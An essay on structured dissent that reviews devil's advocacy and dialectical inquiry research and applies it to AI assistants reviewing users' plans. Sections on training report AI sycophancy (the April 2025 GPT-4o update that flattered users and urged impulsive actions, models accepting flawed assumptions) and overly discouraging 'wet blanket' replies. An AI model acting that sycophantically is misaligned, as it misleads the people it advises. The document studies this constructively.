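# Designing AI assistants that challenge users' plans: what research on structured dissent shows

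## Why an assistant should sometimes argue against a plan

Structured dissent is a set procedure that makes people hear and answer objections to a plan before they adopt it. It has two main forms. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup criticises a plan and its assumptions (the statements that must be true for it to work) without having to offer another plan. In dialectical inquiry, participants build a second plan on opposing assumptions and debate the two until they agree which assumptions to keep. The management scholar Richard Mason proposed dialectical inquiry for corporate planning in 1969. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of such techniques over the following fifty years. Most of the experiments used groups of students, while the case and field studies followed practising managers.

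Research on structured dissent now has a second use, because people bring their plans to AI assistants. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in about 6% of a large sample of conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Roughly a quarter of those conversations were about work and careers, and another tenth were about money.

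Suppose the owner of a physiotherapy clinic wants to open a second one across town. She has found premises, priced the equipment and drafted a two-year budget. The landlord expects a signed lease by the end of next week. She asks an assistant to check the budget and write a covering letter to the bank.

The assistant can do what she asked by correcting the formulas, tidying the categories and writing a good letter. It can recommend an alternative, such as renting a room in a gym two days a week before taking on a lease, and give its reasons. Or it can test the plan's assumptions. Her budget may balance only if new patients fill two thirds of the appointments by the sixth month, while many of her current patients live near the new site, according to her notes. Some of them would then switch to the new site, and she would be paying a second rent without earning more from them. The assistant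 can point this out without proposing another plan.

Management researchers call the recommendation the expert approach, in which the decision maker receives one recommendation with reasons and no organised criticism. Testing the assumptions is closer to devil's advocacy. The owner asked for plain help, and that will often be the right response, since she knows her town and her patients and the assistant has only what she has typed. But plain help also makes a weak plan look stronger. A clean budget and a fluent letter may persuade the bank, and perhaps the owner herself, that the plan is sound when neither has examined it.

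### How a language model becomes an assistant

Whether an assistant raises the awkward point depends a good deal on its training. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next. The resulting base model can continue a document but has no settled habit of answering questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns such a model into the assistant ChatGPT. Developers fine-tune the base model on examples of ideal replies, written by people or by existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to prompts, a set of reward signals scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

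Scores often come from a reward model. Raters look at two replies to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers train the reward model on many such choices until it can predict them, then use its predictions to score replies that no person has read. Developers also use other signals, such as whether an answer is correct. Anthropic has had one copy of Claude grade another copy's replies against the company's written account of how Claude should behave.

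Approval is a flawed signal largely because raters give it before anyone can see how the plan turns out. A rater might compare two replies to the clinic owner, one that polishes the budget and calls the expansion exciting and one that asks where the new patients will come from. The rater has to choose without knowing whether the clinic will still be open in two years. If raters even slightly prefer the pleasant reply, the reward model learns that preference, and reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant further in that direction.

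OpenAI has described a case in which something like this seems to have happened. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. It finished the release the next day and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had reported before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it.

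It is now less clear how much human raters are to blame for sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between replies and found that the preferred reply was only modestly more validating than its rival. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between competing models' replies, the winner was the more agreeable reply in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable in 19.8%, with ties in the rest. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The paper also found pressure towards agreement in grading instructions that tell an automated judge to reward qualities such as supportiveness, and in stored user profiles. Placing a matching profile just before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. *How RLHF Amplifies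 Sycophancy* (2026), on reinforcement learning from human feedback, adds that earlier evidence rarely separated the effect of the learned reward from the effect of the optimisation that follows. Training on approval can produce sycophancy, but a developer who corrected only the raters' choices would probably leave other causes in place.

### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or yield to the user against its better judgement. Without the phrase "against its better judgement", an assistant would count as sycophantic for correctly telling the clinic owner that her arithmetic was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which the model validates a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

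*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) turns the idea into a test with three conditions. The user must express a belief, preference or view of themselves, openly or by implication. The reply must move towards it, and that move must compromise accuracy, independent reasoning or due correction. Politeness and warmth alone do not make a reply sycophantic, but proceeding as if a premise were true or leaving out a correction counts as moving towards the user. An assistant could therefore be sycophantic without praising the second clinic, if the owner's notes plainly show the overlap in patients and the assistant tidies her budget without mentioning it.

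Researchers can measure something close to better judgement in an AI model. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) put factual questions to GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, and had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong or alternative answer. The model ended on the right answer 59.6% of the time with no special instructions, and 81.9% of the time when instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement. The two versions scored almost the same on a test of general knowledge with no insistent user, so missing knowledge does not explain the gap.

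Plans seldom have a known right answer, and there is less evidence about how assistants respond to them. Anthropic used an automated grader and found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 18% of those in which the user pushed back. One example the company gives is a reply telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow, with no plan, "sounds like the right call". *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) is closer to the clinic owner's case. It tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on managerial directives that rested on flawed assumptions. Some models challenged the assumptions and others tended to go along with them, so a manager's chance of hearing an objection would depend on which model the firm used.

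Agreeable assistants do not necessarily make decisions worse. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices drawn from 30 economic and social tasks, some with a chatbot's help and some without. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it moved choices away from that leaning on average, and accuracy improved a little on the tasks that had correct answers. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. The likely explanation is that the chatbot supplied useful information along with the agreement.

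Their main comparison, though, was with having no chatbot. When they instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, it did less to moderate people's choices. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports a worse result for novices debugging machine-learning programs. A highly sycophantic assistant reinforced their misconceptions and led them to perform poorly, and most did not notice the sycophancy. An agreeable assistant can be better than no adviser but worse than a franker one. The reassuring result also may not apply to the clinic owner, because Conlon and Schwardmann's participants stated a leaning on a problem they had only just read, while she already has premises, a budget and a landlord waiting.

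Developers who try to reduce sycophancy can make an assistant too negative. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, the company's term for replies with an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. An assistant that objects to every plan is also of little use to the owner, because she cannot tell from its objections whether a particular plan is flawed.

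### Where structured dissent comes from

Institutions faced a version of this problem long before software did. In 1587, Pope Sixtus V established the Catholic Church's office of Promoter of the Faith, and people came to call its holder the *advocatus diaboli*, or devil's advocate. This canon lawyer argued against each candidate for sainthood, looking for weaknesses in the evidence and contending that the reported miracles were fraudulent, while another advocate argued in favour. The office required these objections even if the lawyer privately thought the candidate was a saint, so nobody had to volunteer them. Pope John Paul II reduced the role in 1983.

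The best-known account of why a modern organisation might want a devil's advocate came from Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale University. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he studied American foreign-policy failures, including the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Janis used "groupthink" to mean what happens when a close-knit group's wish for agreement overrides realistic appraisal of the alternatives. Members keep their doubts to themselves, take one another's silence for consent, and press anyone who questions the plan to stop. Janis advised leaders to withhold their own opinions when giving a group its task, and to assign at least one member to be devil's advocate, with a different person in the role at each meeting.

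Groupthink theory is famous but has not been tested much, with fewer than two dozen studies addressing groupthink itself between 1972 and 1998. It also describes cohesive groups, not one person typing to an assistant. Still, part of the pattern could plausibly recur, because a user who hears no objection from a knowledgeable assistant may conclude that there is none to make.

Mason's 1969 proposal came from corporate planning and was aimed more at hidden assumptions than at social pressure. Fjermestad describes its purpose as exposing management's underlying assumptions and getting managers to take a broader view of the planning problem. The assumptions in a single well-argued plan tend to be hard to see because everything in it fits together. They become easier to see beside a plan that starts from contrary ones. The clinic owner's plan assumes that a new site will bring new patients. A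 counter-plan might assume that the new site would mostly draw existing patients, and spend the money on evening hours at the first clinic instead. Comparing the two plans shows her that the choice depends on where her patients live, which she can look up.

Later researchers compared these procedures with each other and with ordinary discussion, but have not agreed on which works best. In Fjermestad's review, the case and field studies support dialectical inquiry, while the experiments favour devil's advocacy.

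### Decision quality, acceptance and commitment

How well any of these procedures works depends on the outcome considered. Decision quality is how good a decision is by a stated standard, such as blind ratings by judges or a known correct answer. Acceptance is how much people agree with a decision after making it. Commitment is how willing they are to carry it out, which researchers measure by asking them or by observing what they do.

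A critique can improve a user's decision but leave the user less committed to it and less satisfied. It brings up facts and doubts that the plan left out, and the doubts remain after the decision is made. The clinic owner might revise her budget, negotiate a break clause in the lease and sign a better deal, yet sign with less conviction because she now knows several ways in which it could fail. She may also resent having her judgement questioned when she had asked for help with a letter. Both reactions have practical consequences, since even a sound plan needs someone to recruit the staff and get through the slow first months. In the experiments with human groups, organised criticism often improved decisions but left members less satisfied.

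If the second clinic would fail, a critique that weakens the owner's commitment before she signs helps her. But she may also carry out a good plan half-heartedly after hearing a critique, or stop consulting an assistant that was right to object. Designers need to work out when and how an assistant should challenge a plan so that the user makes a better decision and remains willing to carry it out.

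## The three group procedures and their effect on decision quality

A typical experiment on structured dissent gave small groups a business problem and a written procedure for discussing it. Some groups used devil's advocacy and others dialectical inquiry. Many experiments also included the consensus approach, in which members discuss freely until all can accept one decision and nobody is assigned to object. The researchers then compared the groups' decisions. The details matter because researchers have used the same names for quite different activities. "Dialectical inquiry", for example, has meant both a debate over a company's strategy in front of its senior executives and two written plans that one person read alone.

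### How the groups worked

Simko (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*, gave groups step-by-step instructions for dialectical inquiry, modelled on those of the management researcher David Schweiger and his colleagues. The group divides into two subgroups. One writes its recommendations on a form, with the key assumptions, facts and data behind them, and passes it to the other. Until the form arrives, the second subgroup can talk about the problem but does not write a plan. It then uses the same data to write counter-recommendations that rest on contrary assumptions. Both subgroups present their cases aloud and in writing, and then debate them. Each side tries to win, but they must agree on a single list of assumptions, including any new ones that came up. After that, the group writes down a joint recommendation and the assumptions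 supporting it, and may then stop.

Suppose that four partners owned the physiotherapy clinic, and two wrote the plan for the second site while the other two wrote the counter-plan. They would have to agree on where the patients would come from before they could settle the matter by negotiating the length of the lease.

In devil's advocacy the group also divides in two, but only one side plans, while the other criticises. *Conflict Management in Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus-Based Decision Making Approaches* (Tung and Quaddus, 2001) describes a typical version. The planners set out their assumptions and strategy, and the critics look for faults in them. The planners then change whatever they now believe to be wrong, and the exchange continues until both sides agree to accept the outcome. Supporters expected this division to help because people may have less of an emotional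 stake in a critique they have written than in a rival plan.

The consensus approach in these experiments was more disciplined than an ordinary meeting. In Simko's version, which he adapted slightly from Schweiger's, members first worked out recommendations alone and then presented them to the group. He instructed them to consider others' reactions before repeating a point, and to resist pressure to yield when it had no logical basis. They also had to treat any early agreement as suspect and find out whether people had reached it for compatible reasons. The group could stop when everyone could accept the recommendations and assumptions as feasible, even if some members were not completely satisfied.

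Such instructions make the consensus approach a fairly demanding baseline. According to Fjermestad, groups that seek agreement without a set procedure often have unequal participation, too few alternatives and too little critical examination. Simko's consensus groups had guidance against at least some of these problems, but no one in them had a duty to object.

Earlier experiments mostly used the expert approach, a recommendation without organised criticism, as the comparison. In the laboratory, the researchers wrote the expert's plan and gave it to the participants. They added a critique of the plan for devil's advocacy and a counterplan for dialectical inquiry. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984) presented this material on paper or on videotape. Participants read or watched a prepared disagreement and did not have to argue with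 anyone.

### Results against the consensus approach

Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared all three group procedures in 1986. As Simko describes the experiment, MBA students analysed a business case in groups, and judges who taught or researched management rated each group's final recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy.

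Rating the assumptions separately was sensible, because a group can recommend something reasonable for poor reasons. If the four partners turned down the second clinic because they disliked the landlord, they might avoid a loss without learning anything about their patients. The advantage of dialectical inquiry on this measure is also unsurprising, because the procedure requires a second subgroup to write down contrary assumptions and then requires everyone to agree on a final list. A devil's advocate, by contrast, can attack a plan's arithmetic or timing and leave some assumptions unchallenged.

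Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-advancing middle managers involved in strategic planning as they gained experience with the procedures. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry again led to significantly better decisions than consensus. Members of those groups also reported re-evaluating their own assumptions and recommendations more, and accepting the result less. This time, however, the experiment found no differences between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry.

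The two experiments differed in their participants and in how much practice those participants had, so it is hard to say why the advantage of dialectical inquiry disappeared. That advantage may have been small or due to chance to begin with. The advantage of both procedures over consensus is better supported, since it appeared among both students and managers.

With practice, the managers made better decisions in less time, and this was also true of the consensus groups. A single-session experiment therefore partly measures how well people cope with an unfamiliar routine. Most of the early experiments gave participants little chance to become familiar with it.

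Organised criticism may improve a group's decision by helping the group make better use of what its members already know. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, tested this by comparing each group's work with its members' individual work. Under both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, the group's recommendations and assumptions were significantly better than its average member's. The consensus groups showed no significant improvement over their average member. On this evidence, consensus discussion may add little to what a typical participant would have written alone.

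Schweiger and Sandberg also compared each group with its best member. This is a harder test, because the top score among several people usually reflects some luck as well as ability. Dialectical inquiry groups beat their best member on both recommendations and assumptions. Devil's advocacy groups did so only on recommendations, which fits the 1986 finding that dialectical inquiry was stronger on assumptions. Consensus groups did not significantly beat their best member on either. Members of the conflict groups apparently corrected or added to even the best individual plan, rather than just identifying their ablest member and following that person's advice.

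How much a group gains from these procedures probably depends on the type of task. Tung and Quaddus cite a 1993 study by Murrell and colleagues, which found that high-conflict procedures such as devil's advocacy helped with disjunctive tasks, hurt performance on additive tasks and made no difference on conjunctive ones. In a disjunctive task, the group can succeed if one member finds the right answer and the others adopt it. In an additive task, the group's output is the sum of everyone's effort, as when several people stuff envelopes. In a conjunctive task, the weakest member sets the limit. The decision about the second clinic is largely disjunctive, because one partner who has looked at the patients' addresses could save the others from a mistake if they listen. Treating every patient on a busy morning is closer to an additive task, and an official critic would mostly slow the clinic down.

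Experiments with groups that worked through computers gave less consistent results. Tung and Quaddus summarise three from the early 1990s. One found that both conflict procedures led to more valid assumptions than consensus did, and another found this only for dialectical inquiry. The third found no difference in the validity of assumptions, but both conflict procedures led to better recommendations. None found a significant difference between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry.

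*Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (Fjermestad, 2005) compared dialectical inquiry with consensus in groups that worked online. Members of the dialectical inquiry groups believed they had evaluated the problem in greater depth, but their decisions were no more effective. This suggests that participants' own sense of rigour is not a reliable measure of decision quality. People who have debated a question at length have good reason to feel they examined it thoroughly, whether or not their plan is better.

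### Results against expert advice

In early experiments, Richard Cosier and his colleagues tested whether a decision maker does better with a plan and a critique, a plan and a counterplan, or a plan alone. Simko describes several of these experiments. In one from 1978, 108 business undergraduates each managed a small simulated retailer that sold two products. Over eight rounds, they decided on price, product mix, advertising and sales promotion. After the second round, some received an expert's plan alone, some a plan with a critique, and some a plan with a counterplan. A control group received no planning advice.

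The researchers measured decision quality by profit in dollars. In all three markets they set up, students with the plan and critique earned more than those with the plan and counterplan or the plan alone. In two of the markets, the students with the critique also earned more than those without advice. Cosier concluded that the conflict in dialectical inquiry was valuable but that a counterplan might not be the best way to create it.

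Another 1978 experiment was less encouraging. Cosier's team gave 84 MBA students predictions that either conflicted or largely agreed, and asked them to estimate a figure from several pieces of information. Here too, people's impression of the help was a poor guide to its effect. The students thought the conflicting advice was more helpful, but their estimates were no more accurate.

In 1980, Cosier and John Aplin made the comparison with working planners at United Way of America, a charity network. The planners received a case and a committee report by post and wrote a plan in reply. Judges gave the most consistently low ratings to plans from people who had received the dialectical material, and called those plans too cautious. Simko was not surprised, since each planner had worked alone and had nobody to argue with. The same year, Cosier and Charles Schwenk asked 96 undergraduates to predict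 a company's price/earnings ratio from three other financial ratios. They suggested that a critique encourages people to test the expert's assumptions against the data, while a plan and a counterplan encourage them to pick one and adopt its assumptions.

Schwenk combined the two forms in 1982 by giving some undergraduates both a critique and a counterplan. The critique alone and the combination each did better than the counterplan alone or the expert's plan. These results suggest that the critique accounted for most of the benefit. But Simko objects that real dialectical inquiry had always included criticism of both plans, and that Cosier and Schwenk had removed it when they reduced the procedure to two written proposals. On that view, the combined condition, which did well, was the first in the series to resemble dialectical inquiry.

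By the end of the 1980s there were enough experiments to pool. *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (Schwenk, 1989) statistically combined the results of a collection of these studies to try to settle a dispute over them. Schwenk reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same work, and found neither procedure superior to the other.

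Schwenk published a second meta-analysis in 1990 that also covered the expert approach. Devil's advocacy did better than the expert approach. Dialectical inquiry did not clearly outperform it on ill-structured tasks, in which people have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it. Again, neither devil's advocacy nor dialectical inquiry did better than the other.

Devil's advocacy beat expert advice, but dialectical inquiry did not, and devil's advocacy did not beat dialectical inquiry. These findings are compatible if dialectical inquiry falls somewhere between the other two. If a critique improves decisions moderately and a counterplan improves them a little, a pooled set of experiments might be large enough to detect the effect of the critique but too small to detect the effect of the counterplan or the difference between the two. The 1990 result is therefore a reason to choose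 devil's advocacy over unchallenged expert advice, but a much weaker reason to choose it over dialectical inquiry.

Two experiments from the following years compared the procedures again, this time in groups. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk (1995) had groups solve a case problem either face to face or through computers. Groups using devil's advocacy developed and considered more alternative solutions than groups using dialectical inquiry or the expert approach, and they chose a better recommendation. This is somewhat surprising, because a devil's advocate does not have to propose any alternative. A plausible explanation, which Cosier and Schwenk offered in 1980, is that a group given two finished plans tends to choose between them, while a group that has seen its only plan criticized has to work out a solution itself.

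In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) gave 25 groups a complex, ill-structured planning task. Devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry groups but took longer to write their plans. The finding on assumptions reverses the 1986 result, which is another reason not to put much weight on that earlier result.

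Stone and colleagues also measured participants' cognitive complexity, roughly the number of distinctions and connections a person tends to make when thinking about a problem, and put high and low scorers in separate groups. Low-complexity groups using devil's advocacy wrote worse recommendations than the other groups and shared the work less equally. Perhaps a critique is of limited use to people who cannot easily think of a fix, and a ready-made counterplan spares them from having to. The finding is tentative because the 25 groups were spread over four combinations of procedure and complexity, with only about six groups in each.

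### The dispute over what the laboratory had tested

Mason and his collaborator Ian Mitroff did not accept that the early experiments had tested their method. Mason had first used it at a company where two camps of senior executives held nearly opposite views of how the business worked. According to Simko, Mason took the company's ordinary operating data, including profits and return on investment, and showed that every item could support either side's plan. He then presented both cases himself, emphasizing their assumptions, and asked the executives who had watched to form a new plan. His demonstration showed that the executives disagreed about what the figures meant, rather than about the figures themselves, as they had believed.

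Mitroff and James Emshoff later turned this into a longer procedure. Participants began with an existing strategy and worked backwards to the assumptions it required. They negated each assumption and checked whether the data could support a different strategy built on the opposite assumptions. After pooling both sets, they rated each assumption by how important it was and how certain they were of it, and built a final strategy from the ones they could accept. The ratings helped participants focus the debate. An assumption that is both important and uncertain, like the clinic's supply of new patients, deserves far more attention than one that is uncertain but hardly affects the result.

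Mitroff saw dialectical inquiry as a way to learn. He argued in 1982 that people with a real interest in the outcome should use it to discover new options by arguing intensely with each other, rather than to pick the best option from a list someone else had drawn up. He was willing to leave that choice to experiments and decision analysis once there was reason to think the list was reasonably complete. A student predicting a price/earnings ratio from three other ratios has no interest in the outcome and cannot redefine the question.

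Cosier thought managers deserved better evidence before anyone advised them to use the method. He asked where medicine would be if doctors had dismissed all research that did not involve real subjects in real settings. His complaint about the field studies was fair. Mason's executives wrote a new plan, but he had no similar company without the debate to compare them with, so nobody can say whether the plan was better than the one they would have reached anyway. Nor can anyone tell how much of the effect came from the procedure and how much from having a capable outsider spend time on the company's problem. Simko, who was sympathetic to dialectical inquiry, acknowledged that the field researchers had made no statistical comparisons with other procedures.

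The prediction tasks also had technical problems. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, found signs that the order in which participants saw the material could have affected the results. For instance, if people give extra weight to the last document they read, a counterplan placed last could do harm for reasons unrelated to the merits of debate.

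Mitroff's objection is therefore strong against the experiments in which people worked alone from prepared documents, but weaker against the 1986 and 1989 group experiments, in which participants wrote their own assumptions and argued about them in person. Those participants still had no real company at stake, but they did carry out the procedure. People received criticism passively in the first kind of experiment and actively in the second, and Fjermestad's review found that this difference affects the results.

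Some researchers tried a middle course, using business games in which teams run competing simulated companies over many rounds. In *Comparison of Problem-Solving Technologies*, Chanin and Shapiro (1982) placed 200 final-year students in 51 teams, each with a president and three vice presidents. In the dialectical teams, the vice presidents separately prepared three conflicting plans from the same accumulated data. They had up to twelve minutes to present the plans, another twelve to discuss them and six to agree on shared assumptions. Other teams presented a plan for a management critique, and the control teams organised themselves as they liked.

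The game covered twelve simulated quarters, and the study measured decision quality by sales, costs, profit and return on investment. The control teams made a profit of $438,000, the devil's advocacy teams made $808,000, and the dialectical teams made more than twice the control figure. Average return on investment was 14.36% for the dialectical teams and 12.2% for the control teams. The dialectical teams also sold more units than the devil's advocacy teams, 635,000 against 599,000, and produced them at a lower cost per unit, but the differences between these two procedures were not consistently significant across the measures. Chanin and Shapiro assigned whole class sections to procedures, two sections to each, so differences between the classes could account for part of the result.

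*The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) used a similar game based on Schweiger's 1986 design, with sixteen groups of four students and eight groups of four managers. Groups using dialectical inquiry spent significantly more on plant and on research and development than groups using devil's advocacy, consensus or no set procedure. Chanin and Simko took this as a sign of better long-term planning. Both kinds of spending strengthen a company's later position in the game, but a company can also invest too much, so a larger budget is weaker evidence of decision quality than a larger profit.

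In 1992, Simko ran his own experiments with 40 groups of undergraduates, MBA students and managers. He added a variant he called dialectical exchange, in which the two subgroups swap recommendations and each argues for the other's plan. Dialectical inquiry and the exchange both outperformed consensus and performed about equally well, though members perceived less conflict in the exchange. The similar results suggest that people can examine assumptions usefully without defending their own position. Members had to do much of the reasoning themselves under both procedures. Even in the exchange, each subgroup received only the other's recommendations and had to construct the supporting arguments.

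In Fjermestad's review, field studies favour dialectical inquiry and experiments favour devil's advocacy. Several differences between the two bodies of work could explain this. Fjermestad points to leadership, which plainly played a part in the case and field studies but was missing from the experiments. A senior manager can insist that a debate be taken seriously and decide what to do if it ends without agreement, while a group of four students working on a case has nobody in that role.

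The pattern also partly reflects how each side did its research. Proponents of dialectical inquiry ran many of the early field studies, without a comparison group and on problems they had reason to think suited it. Many of the early experiments tested dialectical inquiry without a debate. Counting the studies for and against each procedure would leave both biases in place. Where groups carried out both procedures in full, the results were mixed. Dialectical inquiry did better in 1986, devil's advocacy did better in 1994 and 1995, and there was no difference among the managers in 1989.

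### How far to trust the measures of quality

In these studies, "better decisions" covers judges' opinions of a written plan, profits in a game, the accuracy of a prediction and the size of an investment budget. The comparisons with consensus depend most on judges' ratings, because the 1986 experiment and those modelled on it used them. Expert judges can recognise a plan that contradicts the facts of the case or ignores an obvious competitor, but they cannot observe whether the plan would have worked, since nobody carried it out.

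Ratings could also favour the conflict procedures because groups using them explain their decisions better, even if the decisions are no sounder. A group that has just defended its assumptions is well prepared to write them down clearly and answer likely objections. A consensus group may have reached an equally good decision and explained it less fully. Hiding the procedure from the judges would not remove this advantage, because they would still read the better explanation. The risk is probably greater for ratings of assumptions than for ratings of recommendations, as both conflict procedures focus the group on assumptions.

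Chanin and Simko preferred games partly because a computer calculates the results. Simko added that a group can fully analyse a written case in a few hours and never faces the consequences of its decision, whereas a team in a game faces them in the next round. These are advantages, but a game's score depends on the behaviour of rival teams and on the designers' beliefs about how profitable advertising or research should be. A team can do well by working out the rules of the simulation, which is a different skill from judging a real market.

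Judges rated both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry above consensus in the case experiments, and dialectical inquiry also outperformed consensus in Simko's game, which involved no judges. The advantage over consensus is therefore unlikely to come only from expert judges' liking for well-argued documents. The ranking of the two conflict procedures is much less stable, changing with the task, the participants and the measure. The time available and whether anyone can write a credible second plan are better grounds for choosing between them.

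## What structured dissent costs in satisfaction, acceptance and commitment

In a 1986 study by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, MBA students discussed a case in groups. The groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better decisions than the consensus groups, but their members reported less satisfaction with the process, less desire to keep working with their group and less acceptance of its decision. Simko called this a dilemma, because organised conflict seemed to improve a group's decision while making the group less able to keep working together.

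In 1989, Schweiger and colleagues saw the same loss of acceptance among managers under both conflict procedures, possibly because the managers scrutinized their own ideas more closely.

Schwenk and Cosier similarly reported in 1993 that devil's advocacy increased critical evaluation in their groups but reduced members' wish to work together. They also found that groups with high consensus generally performed better, so agreement does not by itself show that a group has failed to think.

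### What the researchers measured

People can be satisfied with a meeting without accepting its decision, and can accept a decision without carrying it out. If the four partners in the physiotherapy clinic debated the second site, one might dislike the debate but accept that the lease needed a break clause and work hard to recruit staff. Another might enjoy the meeting and vote for the plan, then do nothing to carry it out.

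The experiments measured satisfaction and acceptance with questionnaires. Simko's, for example, used a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Two items covered satisfaction and the desire to continue working with the group, two covered critical evaluation, and two covered acceptance of and commitment to the group's assumptions and recommendations. The first and last pairs each combine attitudes that can differ. A participant can be glad to have finished a task and still want to work with the same people again, or can accept a recommendation but be unwilling to put much effort into it.

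None of these experiments measured whether people followed through on a real decision. Simko noted that research on dialectical inquiry had not examined what happens after the decision, because the groups disband when the experiment ends. His own study came a little closer, because its undergraduates ran simulated companies for three simulated years over twelve weeks. Teams using dialectical inquiry raised their average research and development budget from about $201,000 in the first year to $359,000 in the third, while consensus teams went from $127,000 to $160,000. This spending pays off late in the game, so the dialectical teams seem to have stayed willing to invest for the long term. But higher spending is weak evidence of commitment, since a team could have changed its plan every quarter and still spent more.

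The claim that structured dissent reduces commitment therefore rests mostly on what people said shortly after an exercise. These answers are useful because a group that dislikes its own decision will probably be slower to act on it, though how much slower is unknown.

### Experiments in which the conflict groups were happier

Later experiments did not always find that structured dissent lowered satisfaction. Chanin and Simko gave the 1986 questionnaire to the players of their 1991 business game, the Executive Game, and predicted from the earlier results that the conflict groups would be less satisfied. But participants were more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with consensus, and Chanin and Simko wrote that both students and managers found it exhilarating, especially the structured debate. Their account of devil's advocacy is less clear. In the paper's summary they rank it below dialectical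 inquiry for satisfaction, while in the results section they put both above consensus.

Each of the experiment's four conditions had only four student groups and two manager groups, so a single lively or bad-tempered group of managers could change their result.

Simko's three 1992 experiments used the same game. They included dialectical exchange, in which each subgroup argues for the other's plan, but no devil's advocacy groups. In the table, 1 means strong agreement with favourable statements and 5 means strong disagreement, so lower averages are more favourable.

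| Measure and participants | Dialectical inquiry | Dialectical exchange | Consensus | No set procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction: undergraduates | 1.54 | 1.83 | 1.77 | 2.43 |
| Satisfaction: MBA students | 1.11 | 1.19 | 2.50 | 1.63 |
| Satisfaction: managers | 1.88 | 1.13 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Acceptance: undergraduates | 1.77 | 1.93 | 1.89 | 2.52 |
| Acceptance: MBA students | 1.22 | 1.56 | 2.50 | 2.06 |
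| Acceptance: managers | 1.69 | 1.25 | 1.92 | 3.75 |

Among the MBA students, dialectical inquiry did significantly better than consensus on both measures, by more than one point on the five-point scale. Among the managers, the two procedures did not differ significantly on either measure. Simko judged the differences among the undergraduates too weak to count, and suspected that these students, who were being graded for the course, had been reluctant to criticise their own group. The MBA students had less reason to hold back criticism because their practice session was ungraded.

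The MBA result is weaker than it looks. Simko treated each answer as a separate observation, although every student gave two answers on each subject and shared a team with several others. The consensus average comes from fourteen widely scattered answers by seven students in two teams, so one unhappy team could account for the whole difference.

Participants in the game saw their company's results after every round, and only afterwards said how satisfied they were. Among the managers, the two teams without a set procedure had the lowest returns on investment and were by far the least satisfied, while the two dialectical exchange teams had the highest returns and were the most satisfied. Some of the managers may have been rating their profits. This explanation works less well for the MBA students, whose dialectical inquiry teams finished first and last out of eight. In the 1986 experiment,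 members had no profits to react to, so they could judge only the discussion and the plan.

In *Structured Conflict and Consensus Outcomes in Group Decision-Making*, Priem, Harrison and Muir (1995) gave 38 groups a realistic management scenario and assigned half of them to dialectical inquiry and half to the consensus approach. They predicted that a procedure designed to bring out disagreement would leave people more in agreement. Members of the dialectical inquiry groups did reach greater consensus on the decision than members of the consensus groups, and they also accepted it more and were more satisfied with their group. Feedback from a game cannot explain these results. With 19 groups in each condition, the study provides much better evidence than the Executive Game, and it directly contradicts the 1986 finding.

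One possible reason for Priem and colleagues' result is that dialectical inquiry gives everyone a part in building the final decision, including the list of assumptions behind it. If a partner's doubts about the patient forecast have changed that list, the partner has some reason to support the decision. In a consensus discussion, the same partner might give in to keep the peace and still have those doubts afterwards. This doesn't explain the 1986 and 1989 results, though, since those groups followed much the same steps. The results may differ because of details such as how long the debate lasted or how firmly the instructions pushed the two sides towards agreement.

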